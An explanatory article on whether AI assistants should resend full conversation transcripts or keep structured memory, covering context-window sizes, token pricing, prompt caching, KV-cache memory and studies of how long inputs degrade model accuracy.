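# Why longer context windows are not enough for AI assistants, and the case for structured conversation history

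## How an assistant carries a conversation, and the argument against letting it grow

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is software built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model keeps no memory from one reply to the next. The conversation seems continuous to the user because the surrounding software saves a transcript and sends all of it back to the model with each new message. The transcript grows with the conversation, and companies have built models that accept much longer inputs. Some engineers think longer inputs are not enough, and that the software should keep an organised record of the conversation and send only the parts that matter. Others answer that sending everything is simple, leaves nothing out and keeps getting cheaper.

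### What the model receives

Programmers call a system *stateless* when it handles each request with no record of earlier ones. Anthropic's Messages API is stateless, so the transcript is the model's only source for what happened earlier in a conversation. *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, gives an example. The first request contains one message, "Hello, Claude", and the model replies "Hello!". To continue, the developer's program sends the greeting, the reply, and the new question, "Can you describe LLMs to me?" If the user then asks a third question, the program sends all of this again, along with the model's full second answer. The developer can also write the earlier assistant messages by hand, and Claude will continue the conversation from them.

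Companies measure these requests in *tokens* and set their prices per token. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. In Anthropic's example, the first request is 12 tokens long, the second is 30, and the second answer is 309, so a third request would start with roughly 340 tokens of old text. An *exchange* is one user message and the assistant's reply. *Full history* is the method of sending the whole earlier conversation with every new message.

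Some services now store the transcript for the developer. Anthropic is testing "message threads", in which later requests carry only the new messages and which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets a developer refer to an earlier response or a saved conversation by an identifier. This saves the developer some bookkeeping, but the model still has to process the old text to use it. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and when a developer chains responses together, it bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain again as input.

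The model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each new token it draws on everything in the request through an operation called *attention*. It computes a weight for every earlier token, then blends information from all of them in proportion to the weights. After the words "The capital of France is", a high weight on "France" brings in what the model needs to write "Paris". The model runs this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, and different runs pick up different relations, such as which noun a pronoun stands for. Because the weights in each run are shares of a fixed total, irrelevant text can take some of the share that relevant text would otherwise get, an effect called relevance dilution. More text also requires more computation, although providers can use prompt caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read, and charge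 less when those results are reused.

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it accepts in one request, and the reply has to fit inside it too. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text that trained the model. Everything in the request counts toward the limit, including the developer's standing instructions, documents, images and tool results. If the input alone is too long, Claude's developer interface returns an error. If the window fills while the model is writing, the reply stops there. Chat applications such as claude.ai can avoid both problems by dropping the oldest messages to make room for new ones, but the assistant then seems to have forgotten how the conversation began.

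### How windows grew

Early in 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 1 million tokens. Google compared this with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 128,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. In his talk *The State of Context Engineering*, AI writer Drew Breunig (2026) recalls the hope that year that with a large enough window, developers could put everything in it and rely on the model to pick out what was relevant. People declared the end of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which searches a store of documents and passes the model only the best matches. Google later expanded Gemini 1.5 Pro's window to 2 million tokens (Google, *Long context*). Meta then advertised 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, which Breunig says was hard to run and never really caught on.

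The context windows of the leading models have since settled near 1 million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of that size, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages in its *Claude Fable 5.2 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for that model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for a reply. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has the same limits, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Google's Gemini 4 models have a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox, a company that sells browser extensions for chat assistants. That is about half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted.

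These are the limits for developers. In Google's own chat application, the same Gemini models have a context window of 32,000 tokens for people without a paid plan, 128,000 on the Plus plan and 1 million on the two plans above it. Someone using a "million-token" model without a paid plan therefore gets a window about as large as that of Gemini 1.0 Pro.

### The argument in four premises

The case against simply letting the history grow, and for giving it a structure instead, rests on four claims.

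1. Resending a growing history costs more with every exchange.
2. Models use long inputs less reliably than short ones.
3. A conversation has an organisation that a flat transcript does not mark.
4. Software that records this organisation and selects from it keeps what matters.

Premise 1 follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the fifty-first request carries 50,000 tokens of old text, even if the new question only asks the time in Tokyo. People can dispute how much the extra text costs after the discount for prompt caching, and whether that amount matters compared with the cost of a wrong answer.

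Premise 2 is a claim about how models behave, so whether it holds can change with a new model. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and calls this *context rot*. The term comes from a comment on the forum Hacker News that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog that June. The commenter saw quality fall as distractions and dead ends accumulated, and with Gemini 2.5 noticed the rot at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good. People now use the term for any fall in performance as the input grows, whatever the cause.

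There is serious evidence on the other side. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval accuracy above 99 percent for Gemini. On OpenAI's eight-needle benchmark, which tests whether a model can find particular passages in a long input, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and 1 million. Willison wrote that OpenAI may have solved one of the lasting problems of long inputs. Finding a passage is a narrower skill than making good use of a long conversation, where the user may have changed their mind and the question may not resemble the text that answers it. Still, anyone who defends premise 2 with results from 2023 or 2024 has to show that current models still have the weakness.

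Premise 3 is that the transcript records who wrote each message and in what order, but does not mark that the fortieth exchange returns to a question the user dropped at the sixth, or that one decision replaced another. Suppose a user compares three hotels in Lisbon, spends thirty exchanges fixing a laptop, and then writes "book the second one". A person would easily see that the last message is about the hotels, but in the transcript it comes right after the laptop exchanges. A good model will often work out the connection from the wording. So the premise supports a change in design only if models also get such connections wrong often enough for explicit marks to help.

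The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The software has to recognise correctly how the conversation is organised, decide what to record before anyone knows what the user will ask next week, and pick the right parts when the question comes. A mistake at any of these steps loses something that the full history would have kept. Breunig switches off the memory feature in ChatGPT and Claude because of a similar problem. The assistant stores notes on work and on a family project, then mixes the two.

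### One argument, two conclusions

If rising cost and falling reliability are both real, they support limiting how much of the history goes into each request. They don't establish what to leave out, and several simple methods would limit the history without identifying the conversation's topics. The software can send only the most recent exchanges (a *sliding window*), replace the older part with a summary (*compaction*), or search the flat transcript for messages that resemble the new question. Google's *Manage application history*, a guide for developers who have to store the conversation themselves, mentions both the sliding window and the summary. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long conversations, and the commenter who coined "context rot" was already doing it by hand, asking for a summary and starting a new session with it.

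The further conclusion, which also needs premises 3 and 4, is that software should keep a *structured memory*, a record that marks topics, facts, times or links and from which the software selects what to send. In the Lisbon example, a sliding window of twenty exchanges would contain only the laptop discussion. A search for text similar to "book the second one" might well miss the hotels, since the message names neither a hotel nor a city. A memory that filed the exchanges by topic could give the model the whole hotel discussion, provided that something recognised which topic the message belonged to. Full history would also contain the hotels, and a capable model would probably book the right one. The example therefore supports structure over truncation and simple search, but it does not show whether structure is better than sending everything.

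Someone can accept that histories must stay short and still reject structured memory as needless machinery. Conversely, explicit marks of structure might help a model follow a tangled conversation of fifteen exchanges, where neither cost nor length is a problem. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 1,400 papers, treats compression and memory systems as branches of one discipline that covers everything a developer does to choose and arrange what the model reads. This broader view is useful because the debate often compares structured memory only with full history, when simpler ways of shortening the input are also alternatives.

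### Three ways for a long history to fail

A growing conversation history can cause three problems. It can eventually exceed the token limit, the developer can end up paying to resend text that no longer helps, or the model can use the history badly even when all of it fits, which is called context rot. Isabella He (2026) mentions all three in *Context engineering*, an Anthropic guide to models that work on long tasks with tools.

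Whether the history fits depends on the window's size and on what the user does. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, an ordinary chat would need about a thousand exchanges to fill a million-token window, but only 32 to fill Google's window for users without a paid plan. Long documents and tool results use up the space much faster. A larger window solves this problem until the history outgrows that window too.

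Whether a long conversation history is affordable depends on token prices, some of which rise with prompt length. TrustList reports that OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for requests above 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges more for prompts over 100,000 tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, but keeps a flat rate on its other million-token models. A history can therefore stop being worth its price long before it fills the context window. Prompt caching helps only with the price. It lowers the bill for repeated text, but Anthropic still counts the cached tokens in full toward the window.

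Good use of context is the hardest of these to measure, because the only sign of trouble is a worse answer. Breunig's favourite example comes from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model played Pokémon. In the original game, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him lemonade; in the 2004 remake, the drink is tea. The model was playing the original but wrongly concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours looking for it. Breunig calls this context poisoning: an error gets into the context and the model keeps referring back to it. The window had room throughout, and a lower price per token would not have corrected the error.

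## What it costs to resend a growing history

Take a conversation of *n* exchanges, each *t* tokens long. The first request carries *t* tokens, the next 2*t*, and the last *nt*. Over the whole conversation the model reads

*t* + 2*t* + 3*t* + … + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens. The total grows with the square of the number of exchanges, so a conversation twice as long costs about four times as much to read. For 200 exchanges of 1,000 tokens, the transcript ends up 200,000 tokens long, roughly the length of a long novel, and the model has read 20.1 million tokens along the way. (The formula counts each reply one time too many, because a request does not contain the reply it is about to produce. Here the error is under 1 percent.)

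Real exchanges vary in length, and long text costs more the earlier it appears. A 50,000-token report that the user attaches to the third message goes out again with each of the next 197 messages, which adds almost 10 million tokens. An exchange can also contain more text than the visible messages. Claude's Fable models write out private reasoning before they answer, and by default that reasoning stays in the history and counts as input.

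The imbalance is even larger for models that use tools on long tasks, because every tool call is another request. When Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.2 through its benchmarks, the model took in 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million, or about 100 tokens read for each one written.

### The separate cost of attention

The formula above counts only tokens, but the work of reading each token also grows with the length of the input, because of attention. For an input of *N* tokens, the model computes a weight for each token paired with itself and with every earlier token, which makes *N*(*N* + 1)/2 pairs. It does this in every *head* (one of the parallel runs of attention) of every layer. Doubling the input therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while the rest of the model's work only doubles. This happens even when someone asks one question about one long document, without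 resending anything.

In a long conversation the two effects multiply. If the model recomputed everything at each request, it would compute about *t*²*n*³/6 pairs in total, or 1.3 trillion per head for the 200 exchanges. If it processed each token only once, it would compute about (*tn*)²/2 pairs, or 20 billion, roughly 67 times fewer. Providers can come close to the smaller number by storing what the model has already computed.

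### What a provider has to store

For each token, each layer computes a *key*, which later tokens match against, and a *value*, the information they take from it if the match is good. A token never draws on text that comes after it, so appending new text leaves the old keys and values as they were. Software can keep them in memory and compute only those of the new tokens. This store is the *KV cache*, and its size per token is

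2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Many models have fewer key-value heads than attention heads, because several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, the formula gives 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, per token. A token is about four characters of text, so the cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text it represents.

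At that rate the 200,000-token conversation takes up 66 GB, and a million tokens take up 328 GB. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the dimensions of their leading models, which may well store less per token. Still, the example shows why they don't keep every user's cache indefinitely.

In its October 2026 price list, Google charges $4.50 per million tokens per hour for cache storage on its third-generation Pro model. Storing the example conversation would cost 90 cents an hour, while processing it again costs 40 cents, so it is cheaper to delete the cache if the user stays away for half an hour.

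### How prompt caching works

Prompt caching keeps the KV cache after a reply so that the next request can reuse it. The details differ between providers, and the following steps are from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

1. The developer marks a point in the request up to which the text should be stored, or lets the system mark the end of the latest message automatically.
2. The system checks whether it has recently stored the results for exactly the same opening text. The opening runs from the first token: tool definitions come first, then the developer's instructions, then the conversation.
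3. If it finds a match, it loads the stored results and the model processes only what follows. Otherwise the model processes everything.
4. The system stores the results for the new text, so that the next request can match a longer opening.
5. The stored results expire after five minutes without use. Each use restarts the clock at no charge.

Caching works well in a chat because each request begins with the entire previous one. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to write text to the cache and a small fraction of the ordinary price to read it back. Developers can pay twice the input price for a cache that lasts an hour. OpenAI keeps its caches for at least 30 minutes at 1.25 times the input price, or 12 hours at 2.5 times.

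A developer can pay for cache writes without ever getting a read. If the marked point comes after text that changes every time, such as the current time, no later request will match. The system also looks back through at most 20 content blocks for an earlier entry, so an exchange that adds more than 20, such as many separate pieces of text, can miss the cache unless the developer marks a second point.

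### The bill for 200 exchanges

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens without caching, $10 per million for a five-minute cache write and $0.20 per million for a cache read. These prices appear in both Anthropic's price list and the table in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Without caching, the 20.1 million tokens of the example cost $160.80. With caching, the model reads 19.9 million tokens from the cache for $3.98 and writes each of the 200,000 new tokens once for $2.00. The total is $5.98, which is 96 percent less.

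The same calculation for other models shows that this saving is recent. All prices are in dollars per million tokens, and the last two columns exclude the cost of the replies.

| Model | Input | Cache write | Cache read | 200 exchanges, no caching | 200 exchanges, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 12.50 | 1.00 | $201.00 | $22.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 12.50 | 0.25 | $201.00 | $7.48 |
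| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 | $160.80 | $5.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | $80.40 | $4.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12.50 | 1.00 | $201.00 | $22.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 10 | 0.40 | $160.80 | $9.96 |

The Claude prices come from Anthropic, the GPT-6 Astra prices from OpenAI, and the GPT-6.2 Astra prices from TrustList. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by the website ModelIndex, lists the same input and cache-read prices. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has cost $4 for input and $0.20 for cached input since December 1, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*. With Gemini 4 Argon, the example would cost $80.40 without caching and about $4.78 with it, before any storage fee.

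So premise 1 is true, but at current prices it is a much weaker argument than it would be without caching. With caching, most of the bill for the first hundred exchanges on Fable 5.2 is for writing new text, which grows only in proportion to the conversation. From about the hundredth exchange on, reading old text costs more than writing new text, and the total grows noticeably faster than the conversation because the cost of reading rises with the square of its length. A conversation of 400 exchanges costs $19.96, and one of 1,000, which nearly fills the window, costs about $110. Few people hold a conversation that long, though a coding agent can easily produce one.

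If half of each exchange is Claude's answer, the 200 answers also add 100,000 output tokens, which cost $4.00 at $40 per million, not counting any private reasoning. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its High setting cost an average of $6.72 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark. Resending all 200 exchanges costs less than one of those tasks.

Monthly subscribers don't see these prices, but they can run into usage limits for the same reason. In *A model remembers nothing*, Batitskaia (2026) describes noticing that long sessions with the coding assistant Claude Code cost much more than short ones, even when the questions at the end were as short as those at the start.

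### Coming back after the cache has expired

The $5.98 figure applies only if the user never pauses for more than five minutes. If the user returns after lunch for the 200th exchange, the cache has expired, so the model has to process all 200,000 tokens again and the system has to store them again, which costs $2.00. The same request would have cost 5 cents with the cache still in place.

If a conversation runs over ten days, with 20 exchanges a day and no long breaks within a day, the cache expires nine times. The first requests on those nine mornings write a total of 900,000 tokens to the cache again, which raises the bill from $5.98 to $14.80. In the worst case, the user always takes more than five minutes to reply, so every request is billed at the write price for the whole history. The conversation then costs $201, more than it would without caching. The one-hour cache would protect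 against most short breaks. It raises the bill for an uninterrupted conversation from $5.98 to $7.18, so a single pause of between five minutes and an hour near the end is enough to justify it.

The five minutes also include the time Claude spends answering, because Anthropic counts from the start of the request. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, took 232 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. That leaves the user about a minute to read the answer and reply.

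Because the cache expires, resending the full history is cheap for an agent that sends requests every few seconds but several times more expensive for a person who chats on and off all week. Personal assistants mostly serve people who chat this way, so estimates that assume a perfect cache understate the cost of full history.

### Surcharges on long inputs

OpenAI adds a surcharge to requests above 272,000 input tokens. It doubles the price of both cached and new input, raises the output price by half, and applies to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens. If the example conversation ran to 400 exchanges, it would cost about $54 on GPT-6.2 Astra with a perfect cache, compared with about $36 without the surcharge.

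Google doubles the input and cache-read prices of its third-generation Pro model above 200,000 tokens. The newer Gemini 4 Argon has one rate at any length, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). In October 2025 Anthropic doubled the input price of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 above 200,000 tokens, from $3 to $6 per million. It has since dropped such surcharges except on the small Haiku 5.5, where every price is five times higher above the threshold and cached tokens count toward it.

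These thresholds give developers a reason to shorten a history even when caching works well. But developers can easily avoid them by choosing another model, so the thresholds support premise 1 only for some products.

### Why structure has a price too

A structured memory sends less text, but that text usually changes from one request to the next, and the cache needs identical text. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the match is exact and that parts of the request are not cached separately. This is because attention blends information from earlier exchanges into the keys and values of later ones. If the software edits the tenth of forty exchanges, the stored results from that point on are no longer valid.

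Suppose the history is 200,000 tokens long and the cache is warm. Sending all of it costs 4 cents on Fable 5.2, plus the cost of the new message. If a memory system instead sends only the 10,000 most relevant tokens, a different set for each question, none of them match the cache, so they cost $8 per million, or 8 cents. Sending 95 percent less history therefore costs twice as much.

One fresh token on Fable 5.2 costs as much as 40 cached ones, so a selection saves money only if it is smaller than one fortieth of the history, or 5,000 tokens here. The fraction is one twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and one tenth on GPT-6 Astra. Once the cache has expired, the selection becomes cheaper, because it still costs 8 cents while resending and storing the full history costs $2.00. Memory systems typically also use a language model to extract facts or sort exchanges by topic. This adds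 to their cost and raises the break-even point, the number of questions after which they have cost less in total than full history.

Compaction has a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI warns that compacting the history can prevent reuse from the first changed token onward. But this cost comes only once per summary, and later requests can match the shortened text.

The penalty is for removing or rearranging text, so a program can add structure cheaply by only appending. In the Lisbon example, it could attach a short note to the new message saying that "the second one" refers to the hotels. A 50-token note would cost a twentieth of a cent. It would help with the problem in premise 3, that a flat transcript hides how a conversation is organised, but it wouldn't shorten the history.

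Providers follow the same approach in their own products. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes how Claude Code puts the instructions that never change first, then the notes for the current project, and the conversation last. Anthropic's engineers still broke this order several times. Small changes elsewhere can also force the system to process the whole conversation again. For example, switching on web search halfway through a chat changes the instructions at the top. Anthropic is testing a way to add a new tool by placing its definition in a later message, which leaves the opening text unchanged.

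### Making attention cheaper

Prompt caching avoids repeated work, and changes to the model can reduce the work itself. *Sparse attention* computes full weights for only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, an open model from September 2025, first gives every earlier token a rough score, then applies full attention to the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model. The rough scoring still covers every pair of tokens, so the computation still grows quadratically with length, but there is far less of it. However, the model cannot use a token in a given layer if the scoring ranks it too low.

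A *linear attention* layer keeps a summary of fixed size, updates it with each new token, and never returns to earlier tokens. The work per token therefore stays constant however long the input gets, and the layer has no growing KV cache. However, it loses precision because a summary of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text.

Most recent designs of this kind are *hybrids*, which keep full attention in some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, uses linear attention in 18 of its 24 layers. If the 80-layer model in the KV cache example had the same proportions, only 20 of its layers would need a growing cache, and the cache for a million tokens would take 82 GB instead of 328 GB.

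An experiment by Batitskaia on the same Qwen model illustrates what the remaining layers are for. The input contained the line "Mary had a little lamb", then a sentence about something else, then the start of the same line again. In layer 12, one of the six with full attention, a head put 98 percent of its attention on the earlier "lamb", and the model gave that word an 85 percent chance of coming next. An assistant has to look up one exact word far back in the text when the user asks which hotel was cheaper, and this is the task linear layers do worst.

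Researchers still disagree about whether hybrids lose much quality in practice. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of its M1 model but went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its researchers had found that designs that needed less computation matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse, at larger scale, on problems that required several steps of reasoning. DeepSeek reported that quality stayed about the same with its sparse design.

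More efficient attention lowers the provider's costs, and competition may push it to pass some of the savings on to users. But the software still sends 20.1 million tokens over the 200 exchanges, and the provider still has to read them or retrieve them from a cache.

### The wait before the first word

A model must process the whole request before it begins its answer, so a longer history means a longer wait. When Anthropic introduced prompt caching in August 2024, it reported a wait of 1.6 seconds before the first token for a 10,000-token prompt and 11.5 seconds for a 100,000-token prompt. Caching reduced these waits to 1.1 and 2.4 seconds. Hardware and models have changed since then, so these figures are out of date, but the delay still grows with the amount of uncached text the model has to process.

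Caching also reduces delay. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* puts the reduction at about 60 percent for long prompts, and OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* puts it at up to 80 percent. As with the price, the benefit disappears when the cache expires, so a user who comes back after lunch pays more and waits longer. A memory system that sends 10,000 tokens avoids most of that wait, but it needs time to search for them, and more time if it calls another model to choose them.

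Reading the history may be a small part of the delay when a model reasons at length before it answers. Artificial Analysis measured a 232-second delay for Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, and most of that was private reasoning. Reading time matters most in quick exchanges, such as when a user asks a fast model a short question at the end of a long chat, or when a voice assistant has to reply within a second.

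## Four ways a long input can hurt: dilution, distractors, position and length

Premise 2 of the argument is that a model might answer worse from a long history than from a short one, even if processing long histories were free and instant. At least four effects can cause this context rot, and they need different remedies. If the amount of irrelevant text causes it, the software has to shorten the input, but if a few misleading passages cause it, the software could remove only those.

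| Effect | What makes the answer worse | How an experiment isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance dilution | Irrelevant text takes attention that relevant text needs | Add neutral text and measure the attention left on the relevant passage |
| Distractors | Text that resembles the answer competes with it | Keep the length fixed and replace neutral text with similar text |
| Position bias | The relevant passage stands where the model uses text less well | Keep the text the same and move the passage |
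| Length alone | The input is long, whatever it contains | Add length but hide the added text from the model |

In a real conversation, all four change together. Each new exchange adds text, some of which may resemble the answer to a later question, and pushes older exchanges further from the end. Researchers therefore can't tell from a lower score on a longer input which of the four caused it, and they have to build artificial inputs in which only one changes.

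### Dilution

To compute its weights, an attention head first scores how well each earlier token's key matches the current one. A function called *softmax* then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum over all tokens. Suppose that one relevant token scores *m* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. Its weight is

*e*ᵐ / (*e*ᵐ + *n*)

With an advantage of 8 points, *e*ᵐ is about 2,981, so the relevant token gets about three quarters of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and almost none among a million.

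| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token if *m* = 8 | Advantage needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of *n*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule for a relevant token's lead over the average of the others. The logarithm grows slowly, so going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the lead required.

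The advantage has a limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the gap *d* between a head's highest and lowest scores has a fixed upper bound. No token among *n* can then get a weight above *e*ᵈ/*n*, so every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the set.

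The proof doesn't establish how long an input has to be before this matters, and that length varies greatly between heads. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 7B a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average gap was 5.8 and the widest was 32.7. In an input of 100,000 tokens, a head with a gap of 5.8 can give no token more than 0.3 percent of its attention. A head with a gap of 32.7 could in principle keep almost all its attention on one token among a million. So a model with many heads in many layers may still find a single passage in a long text, even if most of its heads spread their attention thinly.

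Engineers can also make attention sharper as the input grows, by multiplying all the scores by a factor that rises with length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists four methods that do this. Three of them, including the one in Alibaba's Qwen models, use a factor proportional to log *n*. The fourth, YaRN, a technique for extending context windows, uses (log *n*)². If the factor makes the relevant token's advantage 1.2 times ln *n*, for example, its weight is 0.80 among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 0.94 among a million, so it no longer shrinks as the input grows.

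Too much sharpening causes a different problem. In the simplified model that Chen and colleagues analyse, a factor that is too small blends all the tokens until they are alike, and one that is too large makes each token attend only to itself. They find the boundary at log *n*, but other theorists have derived anything from the square root of log *n* to the square of log *n*. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how many tokens score close to the highest one. The right amount of sharpening therefore depends on the text's content as well as its length. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead proposes replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

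A small attention weight on the relevant tokens may not harm the answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a model can learn to discard the part of an attention layer's blend that comes from irrelevant tokens. The relevant information that remains is weak, but the model's normalisation step can scale it up again.

The formula therefore cannot show how much dilution hurts in practice. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested five small open models on inputs that contained one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended with a question about it. The rest was neutral text: random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models did about as well at the lengths tested,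 up to 4,000 tokens, and only OLMo-2-1B lost some accuracy. Neutral text did almost no damage in this test, but 32,000 tokens is far short of a million, and finding a stated fact is an easy task.

### Distractors

A distractor lowers the relevant token's weight far more than an ordinary token does, because it also gets a high score. In the example with *m* = 8, a distractor that scores as high as the relevant token takes as much attention as 2,981 ordinary tokens. Among 1,000 ordinary tokens, one such distractor lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43, and five lower it to 0.16. Conversations contain many distractors. If a user has compared three hotels in Lisbon and asks what the second one cost, the prices of the other two are distractors.

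Liu isolated this effect by replacing the neutral text with sentences of the same form, such as codes for other nouns, while keeping the length and the position of the fact the same. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 11 and 21 percent at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Almost all of the loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code, rather than from codes for other nouns. Across the five models, accuracy on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens was at least 97 percent without such a conflicting sentence and between 25 and 52 percent with one or more.

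These figures overstate the weakness of the models, because nothing in the input marks which of the river's codes is correct. With one rival, even a perfect reader could only guess, giving the right code a probability of one half. Qwen's probability fell to about a quarter of its value in the short input. At 32,000 tokens the river had about 50 rival codes on average, so a perfect reader would give the right one about 2 percent, and Qwen gave it a little under 1 percent. Much of the loss comes from the ambiguity of the question. A conversation usually gives more clues about which value is correct. If the user sets a hotel budget of €800 and later raises it to €1,000, the order of the messages shows which figure is current. Liu's test does not measure whether models use that order.

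The experiment also links distractors to attention. Liu picked the eight heads in each model that attended most to the fact in a short input, and recorded their attention in about 126,000 trials. Their average weight on the fact fell from 0.51–0.77 in short inputs to 0.17–0.31 among competing sentences. The logarithm of this weight explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the input's length explained only 2 to 8 percent. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed.

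Larger models are vulnerable to distractors too. The database company Chroma varied the distractors in its 2025 tests of 18 leading models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading but irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default before they answer were more accurate overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode, so step-by-step reasoning evidently did not help them ignore it.

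### Position

In the best-known experiment on position, Liu, Lin and colleagues (*Lost in the Middle*, 2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. A search engine had picked the others for their similarity to the question. The researchers put the passage with the answer at several places in the list, from first to last, without changing the set of passages.

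Models were most accurate when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and least accurate when it was in the middle. Changing its position could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 percent. The model answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly with no passages, relying on its training, and 88.3 percent when given only the right passage. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with none. A version with a window four times as large performed almost identically on the same inputs, so the larger window had not made the model better at using what was in it.

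The researchers also ran a test without natural language, in which they gave models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 percent accuracy when the pair was in the worst position. Its accuracy was perfect when the question appeared both before and after the list, but repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

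Later researchers often failed to reproduce the U-shape. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They tested six open models with inputs that filled between 6 and 100 percent of each model's window. When the input filled up to about half the window, all six did worst if the relevant passage was in the middle. With longer inputs, the beginning gradually lost its advantage over the middle, and only the end kept its advantage. This would explain why studies with short inputs found the dip and some that nearly filled the window did not. A history of 200,000 tokens fills a fifth of a million-token window, so the middle would be the weak spot if the pattern holds at that size, but the largest window in the study was 128,000 tokens.

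Newer models lose less accuracy in the middle of a long input in some conditions. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either at the end of the input or in the middle, surrounded by other text. When that text was other maths problems with solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8 percent in the middle. Four newer models took the same test. For GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scores in the middle were within 4 points of scores at the end, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle, depending on the model and the input length.

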